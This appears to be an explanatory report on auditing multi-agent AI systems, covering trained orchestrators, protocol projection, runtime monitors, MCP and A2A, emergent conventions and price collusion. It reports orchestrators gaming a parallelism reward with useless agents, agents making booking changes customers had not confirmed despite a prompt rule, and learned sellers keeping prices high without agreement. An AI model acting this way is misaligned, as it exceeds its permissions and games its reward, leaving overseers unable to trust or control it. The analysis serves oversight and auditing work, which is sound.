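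Rewarding an orchestrator directly for how it delegates work also has problems. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 system with extra rewards for running agents in parallel and for having them finish their tasks. An orchestrator can collect the parallelism reward by creating agents that do nothing useful. According to Zhang, Moonshot reduced both extra rewards to zero over the course of training, which creates the opposite risk that the orchestrator stops creating agents.

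### Hard-coded rules around a learned policy

A developer can also write some of the orchestrator's decisions in code and train the rest. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, a system built this way for planning problems. HALO turns a request in ordinary language into a formal planning problem, solves it with a conventional planner, and repairs whatever goes wrong. At each step, an orchestrator picks one of 21 agents, such as one that corrects syntax or removes redundant actions.

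Three rules in code handle the obvious cases: starting from nothing, fixing a syntax error, and stopping once the plan is valid. A small model, trained by imitation without reinforcement learning, makes the other choices. GPT-5-mini acted as the orchestrator on training problems, and Mangannavar and colleagues kept only the runs in which a separate validator accepted the final plan. Further filtering left roughly 12,000 to 15,000 examples, each pairing a state with the agent GPT-5-mini chose.

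Across 11 planning domains, HALO did at least as well as a prompted GPT-5-mini orchestrator and came within three percentage points of Gemini 3 Flash. Orchestration cost $0.004 per task with HALO and $0.18 with GPT-5-mini.

Mangannavar and colleagues call the choices in accepted runs "demonstrably correct", which is too strong. A run can reach a valid plan despite a wasted step, or despite a harmful step that a later agent repaired, and the model will learn to imitate those steps too. The validator also checks the plan only against the formal problem, which the agents may rewrite during the run. It doesn't check whether that problem still matches what the user asked for.

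How much a hybrid helps an auditor depends on which decisions are in code. HALO uses rules for choices that were too easy to be worth training a model to make. In the shop, the most useful rule to keep from the scripted workflow would be the one that blocks payment without the policy agent's approval. The auditor would then have to test only the remaining choices.

### Testing a trained orchestrator

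The simplest test is to replay a saved state, replay it again with one fact changed, and compare the orchestrator's choices. If the orchestrator sends a case to the policy agent, but sends it straight to a refusal when the words "I was in hospital" are removed, that phrase has some control over the routing. Puppeteer's choice depends only on the current state and the task, so a saved state contains everything the auditor has to restore.

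The same saved states allow a comparison before and after training. For a single state, one measure of the change is

d(S) = ½ Σₐ |π_after(a | S) − π_before(a | S)|

Suppose the orchestrator chose the policy agent with probability 70%, the checking agent with 20% and the payment agent with 10% before training, and with 50%, 5% and 45% afterwards. Then d(S) is 35%, all of which has moved to the payment agent. The auditor should use states from runs of both versions, because the trained orchestrator may reach situations the old one never did.

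When an orchestrator also writes instructions, an audit needs to examine those instructions as well as how often each worker is chosen. Nielsen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Conductor alongside the 7-billion one, and the two chose the same workers in the same proportions. The larger model still scored higher on a coding benchmark, which they attribute to its better instructions. An auditor who compared only the choice of workers would have found no difference between the models. Because the Conductor outputs instructions, workers and access lists separately, the auditor could swap the instructions, keep the other two fixed, and measure the effect.

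Changing the pool of workers tests whether the orchestrator responds to what is available. The original Conductor rarely used the weaker open models. After more training with random subsets of workers, it could combine the open models well enough to outperform Claude Sonnet 4. That tests adaptation to a known pool, so the auditor should also replace the model behind a worker's number without telling the orchestrator. The basic Conductor plans everything before any worker answers, so it cannot detect that a worker has become worse. The version that calls itself has some chance of doing so. On the coding benchmark where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, that version's later plans shifted work to Claude and Gemini.

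### Which training signals and records exist

Zhang collected 84 works up to May 2026 and recorded the finest level at which each attaches a reward or other training signal. That level was the individual agent in 23 works, the orchestrator's decisions in 8, and the individual message in only 2. One of those two, C3, estimates a message's contribution by substituting other messages and comparing the results. The collection is selective, so these counts don't describe the whole field, but they suggest that few researchers train on the events an auditor would most like to explain.

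Zhang also says that no method in the collection explicitly trains the decision to stop. This seems to conflict with Puppeteer, which is in the collection and learns when to pick its terminator. Fang and colleagues also train their controller to choose between stopping and continuing.

Even a complete log may not show what a single choice contributed, such as calling the checking agent. That contribution is the difference between two averages:

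E[R | history so far, call the checker] − E[R | history so far, don't call it]

If the orchestrator calls the checker in 99.9% of cases, 1,000 logged cases will contain about one without the check. Training can make unchecked cases even rarer, since it tends to push the probabilities of choices towards 0 or 1. An auditor with a working copy of the system can force the orchestrator to skip the check many times.

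Zhang proposes a minimal trace format that requires the events in a run, the links between them, the rewards, the costs, and identifiers for the run and the task. Events include the orchestrator's decisions, messages, tool calls and human interventions. The format can hold references to prompts and tool results instead of their text, so a company could release the structure of a run and withhold private content. An auditor could then see who assigned what to whom, but would need the content to replay a decision. The format also does not require the version of the orchestrator's weights or the probabilities it gave to the agents it did not choose.

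Companies disclose much less than this. Moonshot has published the components of Kimi K2.5's reward, but not the full training data or the schedule for reducing the extra rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how Codex and Claude Code run agents in parallel, but as of Zhang's survey neither had publicly disclosed whether it trained the coordination. An outside auditor of those products would not know whether to look for the routing rule in written instructions or in the weights.

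## What can be checked when agents follow a shared protocol with no one in charge?

A trained orchestrator is hard to explain, but every assignment passes through it. Under an interaction protocol, no component has a record of everything, because each agent runs its own program, handles its own messages and keeps its own log. However, the developers may have written a short description of the whole exchange before any agent ran. If each agent's program follows from that description, an auditor can learn a fair amount about the group by reading it.

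### From one description to a program for each agent

Suppose the refund shop has dropped its orchestrator. To keep the example small, leave out the checking agent for now. Once the policy agent has the case, the exchange goes like this:

```
policy:  approved = decide(case)
if approved (policy chooses):
    policy -> payment:  pay(amount)
    payment:  send_money(amount)
otherwise:
    policy -> intake:  denied(reason)
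    intake:  tell_customer(reason)
```

Engineers often draw such an exchange as a message sequence chart, which has a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, present ZipperGen, a Python framework that takes a chart in text form and projects it, meaning that it derives each agent's own part. The basic rules are simple:

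- A message becomes a "send" in the sender's program and a "receive" in the receiver's. It adds nothing to anyone else's.
- A local step, such as sending the money, goes only into the program of the agent that performs it.
- Each program keeps its steps in the order they have in the description.

Applied to the refund exchange, these rules give:

| Agent | If approved | If denied |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Send "pay" to payment | Send "denied" to intake |
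| Payment | Receive "pay", then send the money | Nothing |
| Intake | Nothing | Receive "denied", then tell the customer |

The policy agent can follow its row because it makes the choice, but the payment agent can't follow its own because it is never told which column applies. If a minute passes without a message, the policy agent may have denied the claim, or its model may still be working on it. The payment agent can't tell whether to keep waiting or close the case. A time limit doesn't really help, because if the payment agent closes the case after one minute and the approval arrives after two, the customer never gets her money. The intake agent has the same problem when the policy agent approves the claim.

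The repair is for the policy agent to announce its choice. ZipperGen adds the announcements automatically, and sends them to

(agents in the first branch ∪ agents in the second branch) − the agent that chooses

which here means payment and intake. Payment's program becomes:

```
receive choice from policy
if choice is "approved":
    receive pay(amount) from policy
    send_money(amount)
otherwise:
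    finish
```

Payment needs an announcement only of a denial, since it learns of an approval from "pay". Intake needs an announcement only of an approval, since it receives "denied" anyway. Bollig and colleagues give a case where announcements are unavoidable. One agent tosses a coin privately until it gets tails, and a second agent must take one step per toss. Without a signal, the second agent can't know when to stop.

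Multiparty session types are an older family of methods for the same problem. Masters and Yoshida (2026) describe them in *What is a Good Projection?* The developer writes a "global type" for the exchange and projects it into a "local type" for each participant, and a type checker compares each participant's program with its local type. Standard versions don't add announcements. Bollig and colleagues explain that these versions require an agent that plays no part in a choice to behave consistently whichever option is chosen. The refund description would fail this test until the developer added two messages by hand, one telling payment about a denial and one telling intake about an approval.

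Projection is also easy to get wrong. Masters and Yoshida proved that eight projection methods in the literature are correct and four are not. Programs that pass the type check under those four can still go wrong when they run. An auditor who relies on projection should therefore find out which method the developers used and whether anyone has proved it correct.

### What the deadlock proof covers

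A group of agents is deadlocked if it can't finish because an agent is waiting for a message that nobody will send. Payment is in this position after a denial if the policy agent doesn't announce its choice. Bollig and colleagues define the absence of deadlock in terms of partial runs:

for every partial run M, there is a complete run M′ with M ≤ M′

Here M ≤ M′ means that each agent's history in M is the beginning of its history in M′. In other words, whatever point the agents have reached, there is still some way for all of them to finish.

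They prove that this holds for the projection of every well-typed description, where "well-typed" mainly means that the sender and receiver of each message expect the same kind of data. They also prove that if the announcements are ignored, the projected programs have exactly the complete runs that the description allows. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked both results. An auditor can therefore tell from the description whether payment can ever act without the policy agent's approval, provided the shop really runs the projected programs.

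The proofs are possible because ZipperGen treats each call to a language model as an opaque typed action. "Opaque" means the proof doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answer, and "typed" means the answer must have a declared form, which for `decide(case)` is true or false. The proof covers both branches, so it holds whichever answer the model gives, and it would still hold if the shop replaced the model. The projected program determines who receives each message, and the model only supplies values.

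Some of the assumptions matter a lot in practice:

- Every model call returns an answer of the right type. If the policy agent's model hangs, payment waits forever, and this doesn't contradict the theorem. Bollig and colleagues leave calls that never return to future work.
- Every loop ends. The theory covers only finite runs, so it doesn't apply to a service that is meant to run indefinitely.
- The channels deliver messages between any two agents in the order they were sent.
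- The computer eventually runs every agent that is ready to act. The theorem shows that a way to finish exists, which is weaker than showing that a particular scheduler will take it.

A description can also reveal a weakness in oversight before anything runs. In one of Bollig and colleagues' examples, a planning agent sends its plan to a human reviewer and then immediately to an agent that executes it. The reviewer's comments go to a third agent, which writes the final summary. Nothing makes the executing agent wait for the review, so it may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan, even though someone told that "a human reviews the plan" might assume the review comes first. If the developers instead put execution after the human's approval in the description, projection preserves that order.

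### Enforcing a protocol on a model that chooses its own steps

Developers often want a model to choose its next step itself, particularly when it is talking to a customer. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, enforces a protocol on such a model by changing which tools the software offers it on each turn. One of the examples happens to be a refund agent:

| State | The model can | Next state |
|---|---|---|
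| Start | Verify the customer's identity | Verified, or denied |
| Verified | Propose a refund | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | Ask a person to decide | Refunded, or denied |

In the start state, the model's list of tools does not include the refund tool. If the model tries to call it anyway, Concordat returns an error before the tool runs. When a developer defines a protocol, Concordat rejects it if any state cannot lead to an ending. If another developer extends the refund agent with an "instant refund" that skips the approval, Concordat rejects the extension.

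Sikaroudi tested the approach on 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking. Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to push back the first time the agent asked, with words like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again. The standard agent had the rule in its prompt and could use every tool at any time.

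| Model | Version | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs that passed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Neither difference in task success is statistically significant. The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Concordat unlocks the tools using the same keyword test that Sikaroudi used to count violations. Sikaroudi notes that "yes, but not that one" would pass this test. The informative result is how often the standard agent broke a rule written in its prompt, but that rate depends on pressure. The standard agent with Haiku never broke the rule when customers were cooperative.

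The scores are probably the most important result for an auditor. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of them because the final bookings were correct. Checking whether the customer agreed before the agent acted requires a record of the order of events, which the final state of a database doesn't provide.

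Concordat governs one agent's session at a time, and Sikaroudi leaves protocols shared by several agents to future work. Concordat also checks each agent separately for dead ends, so two agents using it could still end up waiting for each other. ZipperGen rules this out but gives the model much less freedom.

### Ordering events without a shared clock

ZipperGen's published implementation runs all the agents as threads of one Python program, and in deployment it saves messages, choices and results in a single database, so an auditor would have one log. If the agents run on separate machines, perhaps at separate firms, there will be several logs, and their timestamps may disagree because the machines' clocks differ slightly.

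The auditor can order the events by cause instead of by timestamp. One event comes before another if the same agent did them in that order, if the first is sending a message and the second is receiving it, or if a chain of such links connects them. If no chain connects two events in either direction, neither could have influenced the other through the protocol, even if one has an earlier timestamp.

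A vector clock keeps track of this order. Each agent holds one counter per agent and attaches the counters to every message. The rules are:

1. At each of its own events, an agent adds 1 to its own counter.
2. When it receives a message, it first raises each of its counters to the value in the message, if that value is higher.

This example includes the checking agent again. It clears a case, then notices that the customer has had five earlier refunds and sends a second message to the payment agent. The clocks below list the counters for the policy, checking and payment agents, in that order.

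| Event | Local time | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Checking sends "cleared" to payment | 14:02:01 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Payment receives "cleared" | 14:02:02 | (0, 1, 1) |
| Policy sends "approved" to payment | 14:02:03 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Checking finds the five earlier refunds | 14:02:05 | (0, 2, 0) |
| Checking sends "flagged" to payment | 14:02:06 | (0, 3, 0) |
| Payment receives "approved" | 14:02:07 | (1, 1, 2) |
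| Payment sends the money | 14:02:08 | (1, 1, 3) |
| Payment receives "flagged" | 14:02:10 | (1, 3, 4) |

When the payment agent sent the money, the checking agent's flag was still on its way. The payment agent's counter for the checking agent stood at 1, so only the checking agent's first event, the clearance, could have influenced the payment. The timestamps alone would suggest negligence or worse, because they put the payment two seconds after the flag. But timestamps depend on each machine's clock. If the payment agent's machine had been running five seconds slow, its log would have put the payment at 14:02:03, before the checking agent found anything, while the vector clock would have been the same.

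The clock shows only what could have influenced an event. Finding out whether the clearance actually influenced the payment agent requires a swap test. The method also assumes that agents affect one another only through messages that carry the counters. If the checking agent had written its flag to a shared file, the clocks would not have recorded the connection unless the file store kept counters too. An operator could also mislead the auditor by falsifying its agent's counters.

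### What a monitor can check during the run

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, builds vector clocks into ZipperGen so that an agent can test a condition about the past before it chooses a branch. The condition may refer to other agents, but only to their latest events that the choosing agent could have heard about. Bollig's main example is an agent that merges a software patch after tests and a security scan. Adapted to the shop, payment's condition would be:

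@checking.order = order, and

@checking((status ≠ flagged and status ≠ pending) S status = cleared)

The symbol @checking means "at the latest event of the checking agent that is visible from here", and S means "since". The first line requires the latest visible check to concern the order that payment is about to refund, so a clearance for another order doesn't count. The second requires that, in the events visible to payment, the checking agent cleared the order and has not flagged it or started a new check since then.

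In the example, both conditions hold when payment sends the money, assuming the order numbers match, so the monitor allows the refund. A monitor that read all the messages in the order they were sent would have blocked it. Similarly, in Bollig's merge example, the merge goes ahead after a test has failed because the report is still in transit. An auditor can therefore use the monitor to establish that payment followed the rule given what had reached it, but not that no flag existed. To guarantee that no refund follows a flag, the shop has to change the protocol, for instance by making payment wait for a final verdict after which checking does no more work on the case.

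Bollig proves that the monitor's answer always matches the formal meaning of the condition at that point in the run. Lean has checked the central argument, but not the executable code. For a four-agent code review, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. This overhead is trivial compared with a call to a language model, but it grows with the number of agents. In a separate test, going from 2 agents to 32 raised the extra data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes per message.

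A monitor enforces a wrong condition as reliably as a right one, so someone still has to write the right one. Bollig asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write workflows from short descriptions, three times for each of two tasks. All six final versions were correct, but in one run on the harder task, the coding agent first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history and found the mistake only through its own tests.

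### Why a correct exchange can still be a bad decision

All of these methods check who may send what to whom, and when. They don't check whether what an agent sends is true or sensible. If the policy agent approves a return that is 200 days late, its answer still has the right type, the announcement goes out, and the payment agent receives "pay" and sends the money, all without failing a check.

Bollig and colleagues ran a small experiment that separates the two kinds of error. ZipperGen can let a language model write the description during a run. They asked six models to write a description that would split an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents and return 0 for the whole expression if it involved a division by zero. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run to produce a description that passed ZipperGen's checks.

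GPT-4.1 passed the checks on its first attempt in all ten runs, but only six of its descriptions gave the right answer. GPT-4.1 mini usually needed several attempts, but got nine out of ten right. GPT-4o passed in eight runs and was right in seven, and the other three models never passed. The wrong descriptions were all free of deadlock, but they set only the division to 0 instead of the whole expression, and so returned −10. The scores matter little because these are older models and a toy problem, but a newer model's description could be wrong in the same way and still pass.

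By the swap test, the protocol has nearly complete control over whether payment can act before an approval, but hardly any over which claims the policy agent approves. If the shop replaced the policy agent's model, the approval rate might change a lot while the number of refunds without an approval stayed at zero. A ZipperGen description names the agent that makes each choice, which gives an auditor a good place to start. But the policy agent's choice may depend mostly on how intake summarized the customer's message.

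### What MCP and A2A leave open

Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach tools and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) to delegate work to each other, but neither does what the refund description above does. MCP in particular is very widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software kits.

MCP specifies how a program requests a list of a server's tools, how it calls one, and how the server formats its reply. Until recently, each connection also began with a fixed exchange in which the two sides agreed on a protocol version and declared their capabilities. The version of 28 July 2026 removes this exchange and the sessions that could follow it, according to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026). Every request is now self-contained and includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities.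 MCP therefore prescribes less of the order of messages than it used to.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) still fixes the order of some steps within a single call. If a server needs more information, it returns a result marked "input required", and the client repeats the call with the answers. According to the project's post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server may ask such questions only while it is handling a request, so an auditor can trace each question to something the user or the agent started. But MCP has no rule that an agent must call the policy tool before the refund tool.

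A developer can add that rule on top of the protocol. Servers that need to keep data between calls now issue an explicit handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. In the same way, the shop's refund tool could require an approval number that only the policy tool issues. An auditor could then see that number in the records of both calls, whereas session data used to be hidden in the transport layer.

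The new version also standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, so a tool can follow one request from the user's application through the server to whatever the server calls next. But MCP's own logging feature is now deprecated, and the changelog points developers to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for tracing software, or to plain error output. Whether a usable trace exists depends on what each developer sets up.

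A2A has more structure. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is meant for agents that cooperate without access to each other's internals. Version 1.0 gives each delegated task one of nine states, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body formed to keep agent standards compatible. An older guide, A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, explains that a task can't restart once it is completed, cancelled, rejected or failed. Any follow-up must be a new interaction, though it can share a context identifier with the old one. An auditor could check a log for violations of this rule, such as a completed task that restarted.

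That rule covers a single task, and A2A doesn't make a payment task wait for the policy task to succeed. It doesn't prevent deadlock either. Two agents could each hold a task open while waiting for the other to finish, and every message between them would be valid. An agent may also answer a request with a plain message instead of creating a task. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference for such tasks lists the task and context identifiers as optional on a client's messages, so linking related requests depends partly on the client.

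In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off in A2A's design: agents don't have to reveal their plans, tools or prompts, which lets companies cooperate without exposing how their systems work but makes debugging, verification and assigning liability harder. The researchers expect real deployments to need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees. Version 1.0 added a way to list tasks, but according to the Agentic AI Foundation it returns only those the caller is authorized to see. If the shop's policy agent belonged to a supplier and passed the hospital case on to a third firm, the shop might see only the task it had opened itself. Whether the supplier had to hand over the rest would depend on contracts and law.

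## Where does control lie when nobody wrote the coordination down?

A shared protocol gives an auditor a description of the whole exchange to read. Some groups of agents have no such description, but the agents still affect one another, perhaps through prices or by copying each other's habits. This may produce emergent coordination, which is joint behaviour that no orchestrator ordered and no protocol prescribed. This coordination can be hard to trace even when every agent follows rules written in code.

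### The market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points in under half an hour, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). The official account is CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US regulators for futures and for shares. In the passage that Mother Jones (2010) quotes, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts at 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market. (E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index.) The investor used a program with a simple rule:

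contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The rule did not depend on price or time. It probably seemed cautious because it limited the investor to a small share of the trading, but volume can rise without any new buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought some of the contracts, then sold them and traded rapidly among themselves. Suppose this raised the volume from 40,000 contracts a minute to 80,000. The investor's program would sell 7,200 contracts in the next minute instead of 3,600, into a market with no more real demand than before.

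Arbitragers, who trade on price differences between markets, then moved to other venues and caused widespread disruption within minutes, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a second, bigger crisis began in individual shares at 2:45 and had mostly passed by 3:00. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price, but a few sold for a penny or for $100,000.

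The sell program kept running until 2:51, when E-Mini prices were already rising. The same rule was in force during both the fall and the recovery, so the other traders' reactions must have mattered a good deal. Chilton thought there was "no one culprit". Under the swap test, shares of control don't have to add up to 100%. If the crash needed both the investor's rule and the high-frequency traders' rules, each would count as having complete control, as with the bad refund that either the policy agent or the checking agent could have prevented.

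Regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (SEC, 2010). The full report is dated 30 September, 147 days after an event that lasted less than an hour. The US later set up a common audit trail for its share markets. An auditor could in principle have foreseen the crash by running all the programs together in a simulation, but they belonged to competing firms and no one had them all.

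### How language models settle on a convention

With learned agents, an auditor can't read even the individual rules. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied such agents in a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't, but nothing rewards agreement across the whole group. Each agent's prompt contains the rules and the agent's last five rounds, but no mention that the agent belongs to a larger group.

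Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters still settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and within 15 rounds with three of them. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents seemed to have no preference. Ashery and colleagues studied this in a version with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The figure was 48.7% in the second round and 56.3% in the third.

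The third-round figure comes from eight possible histories, which form four mirror-image pairs. If the agent treated the letters alike, its chances of choosing M after a history and after that history's mirror image would add up to 100%.

| First two rounds | Chance of M next | Chance of M after the mirror image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played Q, met M; played M, met Q | 54.9% | 84.8% | 139.7% |
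| Played Q, met M; played M, met M | 100.0% | 0.4% | 100.4% |
| Played Q, met Q; played Q, met M | 93.6% | 15.9% | 109.5% |
| Played M, met M; played M, met M | 99.9% | 1.1% | 101.0% |

The average of the eight chances is 56.3%, and most of the excess over 50% comes from the first row. The agents in that row have failed twice, switching letters in between. Those that switched from M to Q usually go back to M, while those that switched from Q to M go back to Q less than half the time. M therefore turns up in slightly more successful rounds, and because agents repeat what succeeded, the group drifts towards M.

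The table describes a single agent given different memories, so an auditor who knew which memories to try could find the collective bias without running a group. Ashery and colleagues conclude that this bias isn't easy to deduce by analysing isolated agents, which is true when an agent's memory is empty. With two letters and five remembered rounds, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories, which is manageable, but with ten letters there are ten billion.

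### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group had settled on one of the two letters, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other. With enough of these committed agents, everyone switched; with fewer, the group ended up in a mixed state. The threshold ranged from 2% of the group with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2 (16 in 24). In comparable experiments with people, it was about 25%. Conventions that the model favoured took more agents to overturn, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

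The range partly reflects the set-up, because the Llama 3 agents were in a larger group and remembered three rounds instead of five. The models are now old, and the convention they settled on, a letter of the alphabet, was trivial. The researchers planted the committed agents, so the results don't show that models would form such a coalition on their own.

Still, a threshold like this would be a problem for the swap test. In the Llama 2 group, an auditor who replaced one agent at a time would see little or no effect and might decide that no agent controlled the convention, even though sixteen agents replaced together would determine it. In the Llama 3 group, replacing a single agent was enough. An auditor would have to replace agents in groups of increasing size, and can't assume that one model's result will hold for another.

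### High prices without an agreement

Prices can coordinate sellers in much the same way. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) cites market simulations in which individually well-aligned agents spontaneously reached prices above the competitive level.

A small example shows how this could happen without any messages. Two sellers each choose a high or a low price every week, and earn the following profits:

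| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| My price is high | 100 | 20 |
| My price is low | 140 | 60 |

In any single week, the low price earns more whatever the rival does. But suppose the rival responds to a cut by charging the low price for the next five weeks. A seller that cuts its price then gains 40 in the first week and loses 40 in each of the next five, even if it keeps its own price low, so it ends up 160 worse off. A seller's pricing program that learns only from its own profits could discover this by trial and error, and so could the rival's program. Both would then keep their prices high.

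Economists dispute whether high prices in experiments with learning algorithms come from strategies like this or from programs that have simply learned badly. For example, a program might try a price cut early on, happen to earn little because its rival was also experimenting, and never try again. Its price would then stay high even though a cut would now be profitable.

The two explanations can produce identical price records, so an auditor has to intervene by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching how the other responds. If the other seller cuts its price too and returns to the high price some weeks later, it has probably learned to punish price cuts. If the other seller does nothing and the first seller's profits rise, the high price probably resulted from a failure to learn.

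### Measuring coordination from the record

When an auditor can't intervene and has only a record of what the agents did, they can look for coordination by measuring how much the agents' joint state predicts beyond what each agent's state predicts alone. Riedl's 2025 study did this using information decomposition.

The basic quantity is mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For agents A and B and some later event Y, a simple measure is

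excess = I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y)

Suppose the refund shop's policy agent (A) and checking agent (B) each answer yes or no, and all four combinations of answers are equally common. A case goes to a second review when the agents disagree. This rule is the logical operation XOR, "one or the other but not both".

| Policy agent | Checking agent | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
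| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Half of all cases get a second review. If the auditor learns only the policy agent's answer, the chance of a review is still one half, so I(A; Y) = 0. The same is true for the checking agent. If the auditor learns both answers, they know whether the case gets a review, so I(A, B; Y) = 1 bit. The excess is 1 bit because the answers are informative only in combination.

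Now suppose that the checking agent always copies the policy agent, and that a case is paid when they say yes. Each answer alone predicts the payment perfectly, so the excess is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The simple measure equals the information found only in the combination (synergy) minus the information found in both agents' answers (redundancy). A group with plenty of both could score zero, so researchers try to estimate the two separately.

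Even a perfect estimate would not show where the coordination came from. In the XOR example, the measure would still be 1 bit if a line of code sent the disputed cases to review. Redundancy may only mean that both agents read the same delivery date. Once a naming-game group has settled on M, every agent plays M every time. No uncertainty is left to reduce within that run, so the measure is zero even though coordination is complete. An auditor would have to look at the rounds before agreement, or compare many runs.

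The method also needs a lot of data. Ten two-state agents have 1,024 joint states, so a log of 1,000 cases can't cover them all, and chance patterns will look like synergy. An auditor can check for this by shuffling one agent's answers across cases and recalculating. If the measured synergy hardly changes, it was probably noise.

### Do groups that organise themselves do better?

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) claims that groups of agents reliably do better work when they choose their own roles. Dochkina compared four coordination rules on invented business tasks, such as planning a security migration. If this is right, companies would have a good reason to use such groups, and auditors would no longer know in advance which agent does what.

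| Rule | How the agents work | 8 agents, GPT-4.1 mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns the roles, and the others work in parallel. | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | The agents act in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or sits out. | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All the agents announce a role, then all make a final choice. | 0.510 | Not reported |
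| Shared | All the agents choose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks. | 0.503 | Not reported |

A separate language model graded each result from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, and the reported score is the total divided by 16. With Claude, the sequential groups averaged 14 points out of 16 and the coordinated groups about 12.3. Sequential groups also scored about 12% higher than coordinated ones with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. No human graded the work, and Dochkina acknowledges that the grading model may give longer answers higher scores.

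The title overstates the result. The rule that gave the agents the most freedom scored lowest, and the winning rule, the sequential one, fixes the order in which they act. It's also unclear whether the improvement came from agents choosing their own roles. Under the sequential rule, agents can read one another's finished work, while the coordinator's workers run in parallel and can't. Dochkina herself attributes the improvement to the finished work. Separating the two effects would require an experiment in which a coordinator assigns the roles and the workers then act in turn.

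The paper compares free and fixed roles more directly in a test with eight agents under a different, free-form rule. With Claude, free roles scored 0.594 and fixed roles 0.574. With GLM-5, free roles scored 0.519 and fixed roles again 0.574. Free roles were at best slightly better with Claude, and they were worse by a larger margin with GLM-5.

So the study gives companies little reason to abandon designs that are easier to audit. The sequential rule is fairly easy to audit anyway, since anyone can read the order of work in the code and each agent's input consists mostly of earlier outputs. But an auditor can't rely on a stable division of labour. Groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names during the experiments. In the refund shop, the fourth agent might act as a "fraud analyst" on one case and a "customer advocate" on the next, and on a third case there might be no agent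 looking for fraud. A few lines of code could block payment until some agent had recorded a fraud check, whatever its role name.

### Moltbook and the appearance of independence

Moltbook is a social network whose members are all AI agents. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from about 120,000 agents over 40 days. The agents are set up to fetch the same instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and work through it step by step, even though nobody appears to be in charge of the site.

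This file appears to have a lot of control over what the agents do. In the 41 archived versions of Moltbook's instruction files, every example of how to post used the community called "general", and 63% of all posts went there. Nearly two-thirds of those were automated cryptocurrency posts, so the examples are only part of the explanation. After Moltbook redesigned the file around 1 March, daily posts fell by 48%.

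Zerhoudi and colleagues treat six such changes as natural experiments and conclude that agents obey hard limits and ignore soft guidance. Their evidence is mixed. They attribute the 48% fall to a new line telling agents not to post "just because it's been a while", which is soft guidance. Their clearest case of a hard limit is also puzzling. From 8 February, new agents could make only 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day. Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0, but posts still averaged 3.6, above the limit, while all other actions fell to about 0.4. A cap of 20 comments could have had that effect only if a few very busy newcomers had made most of the earlier comments. Something else may have changed in the same period, and no comparison group kept the old rules.

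The study also tries to establish who is behind the agents. It uses "orchestrators" to mean the human owners who set the agents up, not a coordinating component. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked accounts on X, all but eight of them with a single agent. From this they infer that Moltbook has no bot farms and consists of independent human-agent pairs.

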